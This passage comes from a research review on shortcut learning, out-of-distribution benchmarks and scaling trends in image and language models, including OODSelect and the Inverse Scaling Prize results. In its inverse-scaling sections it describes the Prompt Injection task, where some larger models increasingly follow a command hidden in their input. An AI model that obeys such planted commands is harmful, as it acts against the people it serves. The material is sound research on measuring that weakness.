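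The training objective can matter more than rank. Mateos Salles planted a different patch in the pictures of each of ten classes and fine-tuned only the image half of CLIP. The gap was at most 4 points when 75% of training pictures had a patch, but 77 to 89 points when all of them did. When he fine-tuned all of CLIP to match pictures with captions, planted patches usually changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. He suggests that the captions, which never mention the patch, keep the image representation stable. However, a patch that always accompanies one class could also help a model pick the right caption, so the reason is uncertain.

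*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of fine-tuning Llama models of three sizes. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better answer in a pair, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses answers marked as good or bad. In one experiment, the good answer to a question about a document was "no answer" in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on a wider range of questions when that share rose from 10% to 90%.

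| Method | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −32.0 | −34.9 | −40.2 |
| KTO | −6.3 | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| DPO | +0.2 | −6.3 | −1.5 |

With supervised fine-tuning, the largest model lost the most accuracy, but with KTO it lost the least and the middle model lost by far the most. The planted pattern here is a habit of answering rather than a cue in the question, and each accuracy change comes from comparing just two training runs. Supervised fine-tuning also used three passes through the data and a higher learning rate, while the other methods used one pass, so the amount of training may explain part of the difference. Accuracy changed much less for most of the other planted patterns.

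### Why size has no fixed effect

Added capacity can help a model learn a difficult intended feature, but it can also help the model memorise the cases where an easy shortcut fails. Which of these lowers the training error more easily does not depend on model size alone. In the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, it also depended on how common the conflict cases were and how noisy each feature was. Wrong labels add further cases to memorise.

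The trend is therefore most likely to change once models can fit every training case, and developers can look for that point in advance. If the small models still misclassify some conflict cases in the training set and the large model is expected to fit them all, the small models give little evidence about which feature the large one will use. Developers could train a few more small models until they fit every training case, which would at least show whether the trend changes at that point.

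## Benchmarks taken apart: what average accuracy conceals

Researchers who plant a shortcut can make it as strong as they like, so their experiments do not show how often shortcuts do harm in ordinary data. Some researchers have concluded from the surveys of image classifiers that harmful shortcuts must be rare in practice. A harmful shortcut raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, so if such shortcuts were common, models with better ID accuracy would often do worse on OOD data. The surveys mostly found that they did better. By this argument, a developer who wants better OOD accuracy should simply work on ID accuracy.

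An earlier result seemed to support the same conclusion. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed to help models handle data from unfamiliar sources. Carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best of these methods on seven groups of datasets. If shortcuts did much damage on these datasets, methods meant to avoid unstable cues should have done better.

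### Inverse trends that the usual choice of models hid

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, disputed the premise that better ID accuracy rarely comes with worse OOD accuracy. They worked mainly on Camelyon17, the tissue slides on which Miller and colleagues had found scatter instead of a line. They started from ten networks of the same design, each trained from a different seed. They froze all but the last layer of each network and retrained that layer with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

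Among classifiers built on the same network, those trained for more passes nearly always had higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so the researchers also trained classifiers in sets of 24, with a penalty when members of a set were sensitive to the same features. These classifiers covered a much wider range of ID accuracy. As ID accuracy increased, OOD accuracy rose, peaked and then fell.

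The decline also disappeared when they kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. The points then formed a nearly vertical band. A large survey by Wenzel and colleagues had found similar bands and reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Fixing the number of passes removes the main source of the decline, and pooling the networks hides what remains because their OOD accuracies differ so much. The common practice of choosing models by ID accuracy has a similar effect because it discards models that might have had lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy.

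Teney and colleagues found inverse trends, to different extents, on four of five further datasets. The evidence is uneven:

- On abstracts of scientific papers, with the test papers from a different period, there was a clear trade-off both within and between training methods.
- On the waterbirds photographs there was also a clear trade-off, but this dataset has a planted shortcut, and the OOD measure was accuracy in the worst group.
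- On CivilComments, a set of online comments that models classify as toxic or not, the trade-off in worst-group accuracy was pronounced in fine-tuned language models and minimal in classifiers trained on frozen features.
- On school yearbook portraits the relation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.
- On hospital records the relation was mostly positive throughout.

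The yearbook effect is small, but it matters for extrapolation because it appears at the top of the accuracy range, where a larger model would probably be. On Camelyon17, the clearest inverse trend came from classifiers that nobody would train for ordinary use. The study therefore shows that inverse trends occur in real data, but the researchers acknowledge that it cannot show how common they are. They also doubt that more data alone would remove the problem, since a larger sample from a biased source has the same bias.

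### When a test set can reveal a shortcut

A positive trend might also come from the test data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, and argues that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, describes a closely related condition in which the shortcut's correlation with the label must reverse on OOD data, or its signal must become weak enough there relative to its noise.

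In the two-feature example from the theory section, both features have a class mean of 1 in training. This example shows why a slightly weaker shortcut is not enough. Suppose only the shortcut's mean changes on OOD data, and compare a classifier that ignores the shortcut with one that weights both features equally.

| Shortcut's class mean | Accuracy, ignoring the shortcut | Accuracy, weighting both equally |
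|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The shortcut still helps at half its original strength. The classifier that uses it loses its advantage only when the mean falls below about 0.41. On a test set with a mean of 0.5, that classifier would therefore score higher, and the model with better ID accuracy would also have better OOD accuracy.

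Whether a test set reveals a shortcut also depends on the training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) illustrates this with ColoredMNIST, handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label. The correlation had the same direction in two environments, called +90% and +80%, and the opposite direction in a third, called −90%. Standard methods did well in the first two and badly in the third. Adding a +70% environment left a large gap between the worst and the median accuracy, but adding a −80% environment made the gap much smaller. A reversed correlation in the training data makes colour a less reliable predictor of the label, so training favours relying on it less or not at all.

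Salaudeen and colleagues audited datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS. Most still showed accuracy on the line, which they take as a sign that the datasets are misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts, and they judged only a few to be well specified. To find more, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the usual associations in the data. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they also advise against averaging results across datasets and against choosing models by tests that do not resemble the intended use.

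The line has limits as a warning sign. A missing line does not establish that a test set reveals a shortcut, since Camelyon17's scatter could partly come from having so few slides. The line can also appear despite a harmful shortcut if the models all rely on that shortcut to the same degree. Suppose every model in the invented family from the first section follows the shortcut in half of all cases, and the accuracy of the intended feature rises from 70% to 90%. ID accuracy then rises from 82.5% to 92.5% and conflict-set accuracy from 35% to 45%, even though the shortcut is wrong in every conflict-set case. The audit's reasoning therefore works best when the models in the plot differ in how much they rely on the shortcut.

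### How OODSelect searches inside a test set

A test set may also contain both cases where a shortcut helps and cases where it hurts. Teney and colleagues mention an early example, CIFAR-10-Neg, which is a subset of CIFAR images on which classifiers with better in-distribution accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduced OODSelect, a method that searches standard benchmarks for such subsets.

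Suppose a weak, a middling and a strong model get two, three and four of six OOD pictures right. Accuracy rises with the strength of the model. But if the weak model's two correct answers are on pictures 5 and 6, the middling model gets only one of those two right and the strong model gets neither, then accuracy on that pair falls from 100% to 50% to 0%. OODSelect looks for the same pattern among thousands of pictures:

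1. Train many different models on the same ID data and measure each one's ID accuracy. The researchers used between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, varying the architecture, pretraining and training settings.
2. Build a matrix *Z* with a row for each model and a column for each OOD example. An entry is 1 if the model gets the example right and 0 if it gets it wrong.
3. Fix the number of examples to select, *S*. A list of zeros and ones, *s*, marks the selected examples, and averaging the marked columns of *Z* gives every model's accuracy on them.
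4. Convert the ID accuracies and the selected OOD accuracies to probit units, and look for the *s* that makes the correlation between them as low as possible.
5. Since there are far too many subsets to try, let each entry of *s* take any value between 0 and 1, and use gradient descent to minimise

   correlation + λ · (*S* − sum of the entries of *s*)²

The second term keeps the total close to *S*, and λ sets how strongly. To check the result on other models, the researchers used 60% of the models to find the subset, 20% to choose between versions of the search, and the last 20% to measure the correlation they report.

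Gradient descent may miss the best subset, so a failed search would not prove that no such subset exists.

### What the search found

Chest X-rays were the strongest case. The models learned from four collections to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, and the OOD images came from a fifth. Across all 71,433 OOD images, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 (about 77%), it was −0.60. The paper's full results list a weaker correlation of −0.46 for a subset of that size, but −0.99 for one of 30,000.

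For wildlife, the researchers used the camera-trap photographs from Beery and colleagues, with one location held out. The correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 OOD photographs and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while many of the photographs left out showed the animal in daylight at the centre of the frame.

The researchers counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as an inverse trend. The table gives the largest subset they reported for each dataset. Pearson correlation measures how close the points are to a straight line, and a few unusual models can change it a lot. Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models, so unusual models affect it less.

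| OOD test set | Pearson, whole set | Size of subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS, everyday objects | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
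| Camera traps | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues write that the Spearman results leave their conclusions unchanged. That holds for the X-rays and the comments. But the correlation changes from negative under Pearson to positive under Spearman for one of the two Camelyon17 hospitals and for PACS, in which models learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches. A few models with unusual accuracies probably account for the negative Pearson figures. The effect in PACS was weak by either measure, and the Pearson correlation was already about zero by 750 sketches. The 1,000 wildlife photographs also have a Spearman correlation of only −0.22.

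Across the whole CivilComments OOD set, models' in-distribution and OOD accuracy have an almost perfect linear relationship, but nearly half of the comments form a subset with a strong inverse trend. Teney and colleagues had already found a trade-off in worst-group accuracy on the same dataset.

A subset containing 77% of the X-rays can have a negative trend while the whole set has a strongly positive one, because correlation gives the direction of a trend but not how much accuracy changes. If a better model loses 2 points on that subset and gains 20 on the rest, its overall accuracy still rises by about 3 points. The subset's correlation would also be negative if better models did worse on only 10,000 of its images and all the models did equally well on the other 45,000, so the 77% is not the share of X-rays on which a shortcut does harm.

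### Would a search like this always succeed?

A search through tens of thousands of examples might find a negative subset by chance. Measuring the correlation on held-out models is the main protection against this, because a subset that fitted the quirks of the first group of models should not give a negative correlation on the others. The held-out models could share those quirks if both groups contain, say, ResNets, so the researchers also split the models so that no architecture family appeared in both groups. With this split, the correlation on the X-rays changed in strength, but their conclusion held.

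Random subsets showed the same trend as the whole test set. In subsets of 5,000 X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for a random subset and −0.98 for the one OODSelect found, so a smaller sample alone does not reverse the trend.

The researchers also tested whether OODSelect had just found the hardest examples, by selecting those that the most models got wrong. They report correlations near zero for these subsets. Many of the smallest subsets have a correlation of exactly 0.00, presumably because every model gets every example wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. Some larger ones show a moderate inverse correlation, reaching −0.44 on 7,500 X-rays and −0.51 on 500 patches from hospital 5. Difficulty could therefore explain part of the effect, though OODSelect reached a much stronger −0.98 with the same number of X-rays.

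These controls make chance an unlikely explanation for the X-ray result, but they do not show that a shortcut caused it. Wrong labels could produce the same pattern. In a task with two answers, a model that is truly right on 80% of cases scores 20% on mislabelled ones, and a model that is right on 90% scores 10%. This inverse trend would hold on new models even if none of them used a shortcut. The test with the hardest examples only partly addresses this, since some mislabelled images would also produce the moderate inverse trends it found.

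Knowing what the selected examples have in common would provide better evidence. In the X-ray subset, the share of images with no abnormality was almost the same as in the whole set (39% and 38%), so the search had not just picked out one class. One group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common in the subset (68% against 61%), and the subset also differed significantly in sex, race and the presence of support devices. Devices are a plausible shortcut. Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. But a difference in how often devices appear does not establish that the models used them. For the other image sets, the researchers asked AI models what distinguished the selected pictures and got inconsistent answers.

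The subsets are also specific to the models that produced them. When the researchers tested vision-language models zero-shot on the selected images, the correlations were positive on every image dataset, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. They warn against reading this as robustness, because these models may have seen all the images in training, or may have trained on neither the ID nor the OOD source. A subset found with small models trained with one recipe may therefore not be a useful warning about a large model trained with another.

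Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failure. On one view, which the paper associates with Wenzel and colleagues, a correlation that still helps on average across the OOD data is not spurious. A developer who cares only about average accuracy on similar data could accept this view and use the overall line. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that some biases, such as the association between occupation and gender, appear in both the training and test data, so average accuracy looks fine while accuracy suffers for people who do not fit the pattern. The overall line gives little information about how accurate a larger model would be for those people.

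### Known shortcuts in question answering

Finding a suspicious subset does not show which shortcut is involved. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) started instead with five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question or one of a typical length. Earlier studies had documented all five in models that answer questions by marking a span of text. The researchers studied five of the most downloaded models trained on SQuAD, a standard set of questions, along with others they trained.

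For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it cannot, and measured the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. They then ranked the models by average drop and used Kendall's τ to compare this ranking with the ranking by accuracy on each test set. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The last column below shows how much a model relied on SQuAD's shortcuts when the researchers trained it on that dataset instead.

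| Dataset | τ with the shortcut ranking | Average drop after training on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09 |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 3.17 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22 |

A τ of 0.81 means that the two rankings agree on the order of about 90% of model pairs. For NaturalQuestions the figure is about 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance and much lower than the figure for ordinary ID accuracy. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions makes accuracy depend mainly on how well a model handles the format.

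Even when a test set has a high τ, its top-ranked model may not be the best one. Choosing the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could give one that relied on shortcuts 23% more on average. The average also hides differences between shortcuts. AdversarialQA had a τ of 0.82 for the shortcut based on distance from the question's words but only 0.24 for the one based on answer length, and no test set exceeded 0.29 for answer length.

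The last column helps explain why OOD accuracy can miss a shortcut. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD, so the same shortcuts evidently work in those datasets too. A shortcut could therefore raise a model's accuracy on both the ID and OOD tests. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was also the best test set for ranking models by their shortcut reliance.

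A developer could make the same comparison with small models before choosing which OOD accuracy to extrapolate. The comparison would cover only known shortcuts, and some of the drop in accuracy may come from harder questions in the group where the shortcut fails.

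## Language-model families measured size by size

Most of the models compared so far differed in many ways besides size. Developers of language models often release a scaling family of five or ten sizes, so researchers can plot results against size. Some quantities follow a smooth curve over a hundredfold range of sizes, while others get worse over most of the range and recover at the largest sizes.

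### Fitting a power law

Taking logarithms of both sides of the power law *E* = *a* · *N^b*, where *N* is again the number of parameters, gives

log *E* = log *a* + *b* · log *N*

On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent *b*. To fit one, researchers take the logarithm of each model's size and of its measured value, then fit a straight line by least squares. With an exponent of −0.33, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the value by 10^(−0.33), or about 0.47.

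Kukreja and colleagues fitted such lines to their measurements of misleading prefixes. Besides the false statements and stray words described earlier, they tried true statements on the same topic (the capital of France, when the question is about Germany) and true statements on an unrelated topic, such as dolphins. They repeated the experiment on a second family, Pythia, using six models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

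| Prefix | Cerebras-GPT: *b* | *R*² | Pythia: *b* | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | −0.330 | 0.926 | −0.258 | 0.998 |
| True, same topic | −0.135 | 0.977 | −0.089 | 0.836 |
| True, unrelated | +0.091 | 0.879 | +0.078 | 0.938 |
| Stray word | +0.217 | 0.905 | +0.156 | 0.916 |

In both families, statements that bear on the question sway larger models less, and irrelevant words sway them more. The researchers suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns from the prompt and at filtering out claims that conflict with what they learned in training, and that this filtering does not apply when the prefix is a stray word, because the word makes no claim. They did not look inside the models to test this.

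The trend ran in the same direction in both families but at different levels. A false statement raised the misleading word's score by 4.85 in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and by 6.50 in a somewhat larger Cerebras-GPT model. A line fitted to one family would therefore give poor forecasts for the other.

A high *R*² over seven models also doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the next one. Fitting the false-statement trend to the four smallest Cerebras-GPT models gives a forecast of 2.39 for the largest, close to the measured 2.30. Adding the fifth model makes the forecast worse, lowering it to 1.56. That model, with 2.7 billion parameters, had an unusually low value of 2.46, and the next size up had 2.77. With so few points, one unusual model near the end of the range can greatly change the slope of the fitted line.

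Being swayed is also different from getting the answer wrong. After a stray word, the right answer's lead over that word was 5.54 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and 8.24 in the largest, or odds of about 250 to 1 and 3,800 to 1. The stray word reduced the lead more in the larger model, but that lead was much larger to begin with. Larger models were less likely to prefer the stray word to the right answer, although extrapolating only the increase in score would suggest the opposite. After a false statement, the false answer was ahead on average in every model except the largest.

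A further limitation is that a power law either always rises or always falls, and does so smoothly. Fitting one therefore assumes that the trend will not reverse or jump suddenly.

### Gaps between test populations

An average over a whole test set can fall smoothly while some parts of it improve much faster than others. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured this by fitting a power law to a ratio of errors. If the error on each part follows its own power law in training compute *F*, then

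error on the group of interest / error on the baseline = γ · *F*^Δβ

Here γ reflects the gap at the start and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. The gap closes if Δβ is negative, stays the same if it is zero and widens if it is positive.

They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three text collections, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations per model. At each compute budget they tried several combinations of model size and amount of data and kept the best.

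On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the gaps mostly closed. In models trained on one of the collections, a mix of web pages and machine-written rephrasings, a hundredfold increase in compute reduced the loss from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and technology questions and from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions. The ratio of humanities loss to science loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03, which corresponds to a Δβ of about −0.05. If the same law continued for another factor of ten, the humanities loss would be 8% lower than the science loss. The formula doesn't make a closing gap stop at zero, so it is safer to use within the measured range than beyond it.

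The models improved on all the regional varieties of English, but at different rates. Relative to American English, they gained 0.3 to 0.5% on Canadian English for each tenfold increase in compute, stayed about level on Singaporean English and lost 0.3 to 0.9% on Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. Some rankings also changed. In models trained on openly licensed text, performance on Singaporean English started below performance on Nigerian English and overtook it at about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, so a developer who tested only the smallest models would have misjudged which of the two would be weaker in larger ones.

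Across ten varieties of English, the slope correlated at 0.82 to 0.84 with the number of English speakers online in each region when linguists collected the test texts. This suggests that groups with little training text fall behind as models grow, though the ten regions also differ in many other ways.

The researchers then varied model size and training data separately. The gaps shifted as model size increased with the amount of text held fixed, whereas training a model of fixed size on more text improved every variety about equally. Training a small model for longer therefore does not show how the gaps will change in a larger one.

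The same method could compare error on cases where a shortcut works with error on conflict cases, where it fails. The sign of Δβ would show whether the two errors diverge as models grow. This would require error on conflict cases to follow a power law, but in several of the experiments with planted shortcuts, the curves bent away from one.

The format of the questions also affects whether researchers see a trend. When Held and colleagues scored MMLU by the letter of the chosen option, scale explained 28% of the variation in loss. Scoring the full text of each option without showing the list of options raised this to 68%, but the best model's accuracy dropped from 82.0% to 57.7%. When they showed the options and scored the letter together with the text, scale explained 61% of the variation and the best model's accuracy was 81.3%. An irregular curve may therefore come from the test format rather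 than the models.

### Lines between losses

Accuracy on the line has a close relative for language models, which plots one loss against another. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, collected more than 6,000 checkpoints and found that the loss on one dataset, *L*ᵧ, usually follows the loss on another, *L*ₓ, along a shifted power law:

*L*ᵧ ≈ *K* · (*L*ₓ − *E*ₓ)^κ + *E*ᵧ

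*E*ₓ and *E*ᵧ are the lowest losses that models trained on a given collection of text could reach on the two datasets, and *K* and κ are fitted constants. The curve described early checkpoints with high losses less well.

The researchers then changed one part of the setup at a time to see what moved the curve. Changing the pretraining data moved it a lot. Changing how the text is split into tokens had a small effect. Model size, the length of text a model can read at once and the optimiser settings made almost no difference. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text quite differently, also barely moved the curve. The table compares models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training.

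| Pretraining data | Model | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test tasks | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |

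Two of the Llama models have the same loss on general text, but their losses on the test tasks differ by 0.74. The Pile models have the lowest loss on general text and still do much worse on the test tasks than the FineWeb-Edu models.

A developer choosing small models to forecast from should first match the large model's pretraining data. A small model with the same data but another architecture should predict the large model better than one with the same architecture but other data. Even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted the curve slightly, so a filtering step added just before the large run could make the earlier small models less informative. Miller and colleagues had found a similar effect in image classifiers, where pretraining moved models to a different line on some tasks.

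The finding that size hardly matters comes from a limited range of models. The researchers trained models of up to about 420 million parameters and added public models to extend the comparison. They think much larger models are unlikely to depart from the curve, but they did not test this. Their finding can be true even though size did affect the gaps between varieties of English, because those gaps changed by less than 1% for each tenfold increase in compute, which would be hard to see on a plot of losses that differ by whole units.

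A smooth loss curve also may not show which answers a model would choose. Mamba never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, but its loss followed the shifted power law as well as it did on any other benchmark. The test loss measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer. As that probability rises, a wrong answer that a shortcut favours can also become more likely, as long as other wrong answers become less likely.

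### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In 2022 a group of researchers offered cash prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Entrants could measure their tasks on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then tested the entries on private model families from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task would not win by exploiting the quirks of one family. The models' training runs ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations.

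Wrongly labelled answers can easily produce inverse scaling, so the organisers had people answer a sample of each winning task. Their answers matched the labels at least 98% of the time. Of 99 entries, 11 won third prizes. None won a first or second prize, partly because the entries did not show convincingly that the failures would matter in real use.

The paper proposes four causes:

- **Strong priors.** The model follows text it has memorised instead of the prompt. In Memo Trap, it has to end the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". In Resisting Correction it has to repeat a sentence with its typing error, in Redefine it has to answer as if π were 462, and in Prompt Injection it has to ignore a command hidden in its input.
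- **Unwanted imitation.** The model reproduces common human mistakes. Modus Tollens asks whether a valid logical deduction is correct, and people often get this kind wrong.
- **Distractor tasks.** An easier task resembles the intended one. The examples are Sig Figs (rounding), NeQA (questions with "not" added), Pattern Match Suppression (breaking a repeating pattern) and Into the Unknown (choosing the fact that adds something new).
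- **Misleading examples.** The prompt contains correctly answered examples that also fit a wrong rule. This group contains Hindsight Neglect, about bets, and Repetitive Algebra, where most of the example answers are the same number.

One question in Sig Figs is to round 93,786.33378597 to two significant digits. The options are 94,000, which is right, and 93,786.33, which is rounded to two decimal places. A model that cannot round will guess and get about half of such questions right, while one that has learned to round to decimal places but doesn't distinguish this from significant digits will get nearly all of them wrong. Most model families in the contest started near 50% and fell well below it at larger sizes.

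In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt gives ten solved examples, and in each one the bettor either won money on a good bet or lost money on a bad one. In one of the questions posed after these examples, David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of gaining $5, and he won. The bet was worth 0.06 · $5 − 0.94 · $50 = −$46.70 on average, so he was wrong to take it. But the ten examples also fit the rule "the decision was right if the person won", which gives the opposite answer for David.

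The examples act like a tiny training set in which the shortcut and the intended feature always coincide, as species and background did in the bird photographs. In the final question, the two conflict. Small models scored near chance because they picked up neither rule. Beyond about 10²² training operations, models increasingly followed the shortcut, the outcome of the bet, and scored below chance.

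Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, did not reliably help. On the Resisting Correction task, two tuned families showed stronger inverse scaling than untuned ones, even though the task is to follow an instruction.

### A larger family turns the curve round

The largest training run in the contest used about 563 zettaFLOPs, where one zettaFLOP is 10²¹ operations. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same tasks with the same prompts on PaLM, a Google family whose largest model had 540 billion parameters and took about 2,530 zettaFLOPs to train. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except those for Prompt Injection, which are losses, so lower is better.

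| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
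| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Improving |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |

Six of the eleven tasks became U-shaped, one improved steadily and four stayed inverse. For Sig Figs, NeQA and Memo Trap, the recovery appeared only in the largest model. Scores on Sig Figs fell from 40.8% to 26.8% across the three smaller models, so a forecaster who had only those models would have expected a further decline, but the 540-billion-parameter model scored 59.9%.

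On four of the six U-shaped tasks, performance recovered only partly, and the largest model still did worse than the smallest. It did better on the other two, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. The first point of each curve is not quite comparable with the others, because the 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the rest on 780 billion.

The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "yes", so a model's score is the share of questions to which it answers "yes". The swing from 100% to 0% and back to 76% could come from a changing preference for that word, with little change in logical ability.

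With only four sizes, a single score can determine the apparent shape of the curve. An earlier version of the paper counted one U-shape too few because the 62-billion-parameter scores for Hindsight Neglect and NeQA were accidentally swapped.

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. On Prompt Injection, McKenzie and colleagues found that several families improved up to about 10²¹ training operations and then got worse. The smallest models could not do the basic task of repeating or capitalising a sentence. Somewhat larger ones could, and still larger ones began to follow the hidden command. A developer who stopped measuring at 10²¹ would have forecast steady progress on a security problem that got worse in larger models.

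The shape also depends on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example in front of each question, none of the four inverse tasks remained inverse. Asking the models to reason step by step, with a solved example, raised the largest model's score on NeQA from 40.0% to 89.0%, and the trend became positive overall. But the same technique lowered that model's score on Sig Figs from 59.9% to 32.5%.

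### How a distractor can produce a U-shape

Both papers suggest that a U-shape appears when models master an easy distractor task before the intended one. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task and get the answer wrong, while large ones do the intended task.

A small formula makes the account more precise. Suppose a question has two options, and a model does the intended task with probability *t*. When it doesn't, it does the distractor task with probability *d*, which always gives the wrong answer, and otherwise it guesses. Then

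accuracy = *t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *d*)/2

| Model | *t* | *d* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0.10 | 45% |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.80 | 19% |
| Large | 0.80 | 0.95 | 80.5% |

While *t* is close to zero, accuracy is about (1 − *d*)/2, so the falling part of the curve shows how quickly models are learning the distractor task but reveals almost nothing about when they will learn the intended one. Extrapolating it therefore cannot predict where accuracy will start to rise. Once *d* is near 1, accuracy is close to zero, and any growth in *t* will raise it.

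This suggests measuring *t* separately, on questions where the distractor gives no answer. In Sig Figs, both options could be roundings to significant digits, with only one correct. If small models improved on these questions while getting worse on the original ones, a recovery would be more likely. Wei and colleagues caution that testing the two tasks separately would be imperfect, because the tasks may help as well as hinder each other. A model that can do the intended task on its own might also keep choosing the distractor when both are available.

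This account is still a hypothesis, and the researchers who proposed it call it speculative. They named a plausible distractor for all eleven tasks, including the four on which performance kept falling as models grew and the one on which it kept improving. If a distractor can be found for every trend, finding one does not predict whether performance will rise or fall with model size, or at what size the trend will reverse.

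The four proposed causes lead to different expectations. McKenzie and colleagues think distractor tasks and misleading examples fit a U-shape, because a more capable model can work out the intended task. They find the effects of strong priors and unwanted imitation harder to predict. Larger models might learn when to prioritise the prompt over memorised text, but training also rewards them for reproducing that text more closely. PaLM's results fit this division only loosely, since two of the four distractor tasks still showed inverse scaling.

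### Later models on the same tasks

The models in both studies are now several generations old, and later ones solve many of the tasks. GPT-4, released in 2023, did well on Into the Unknown and was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then reached 100% with GPT-4. But on Memo Trap, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

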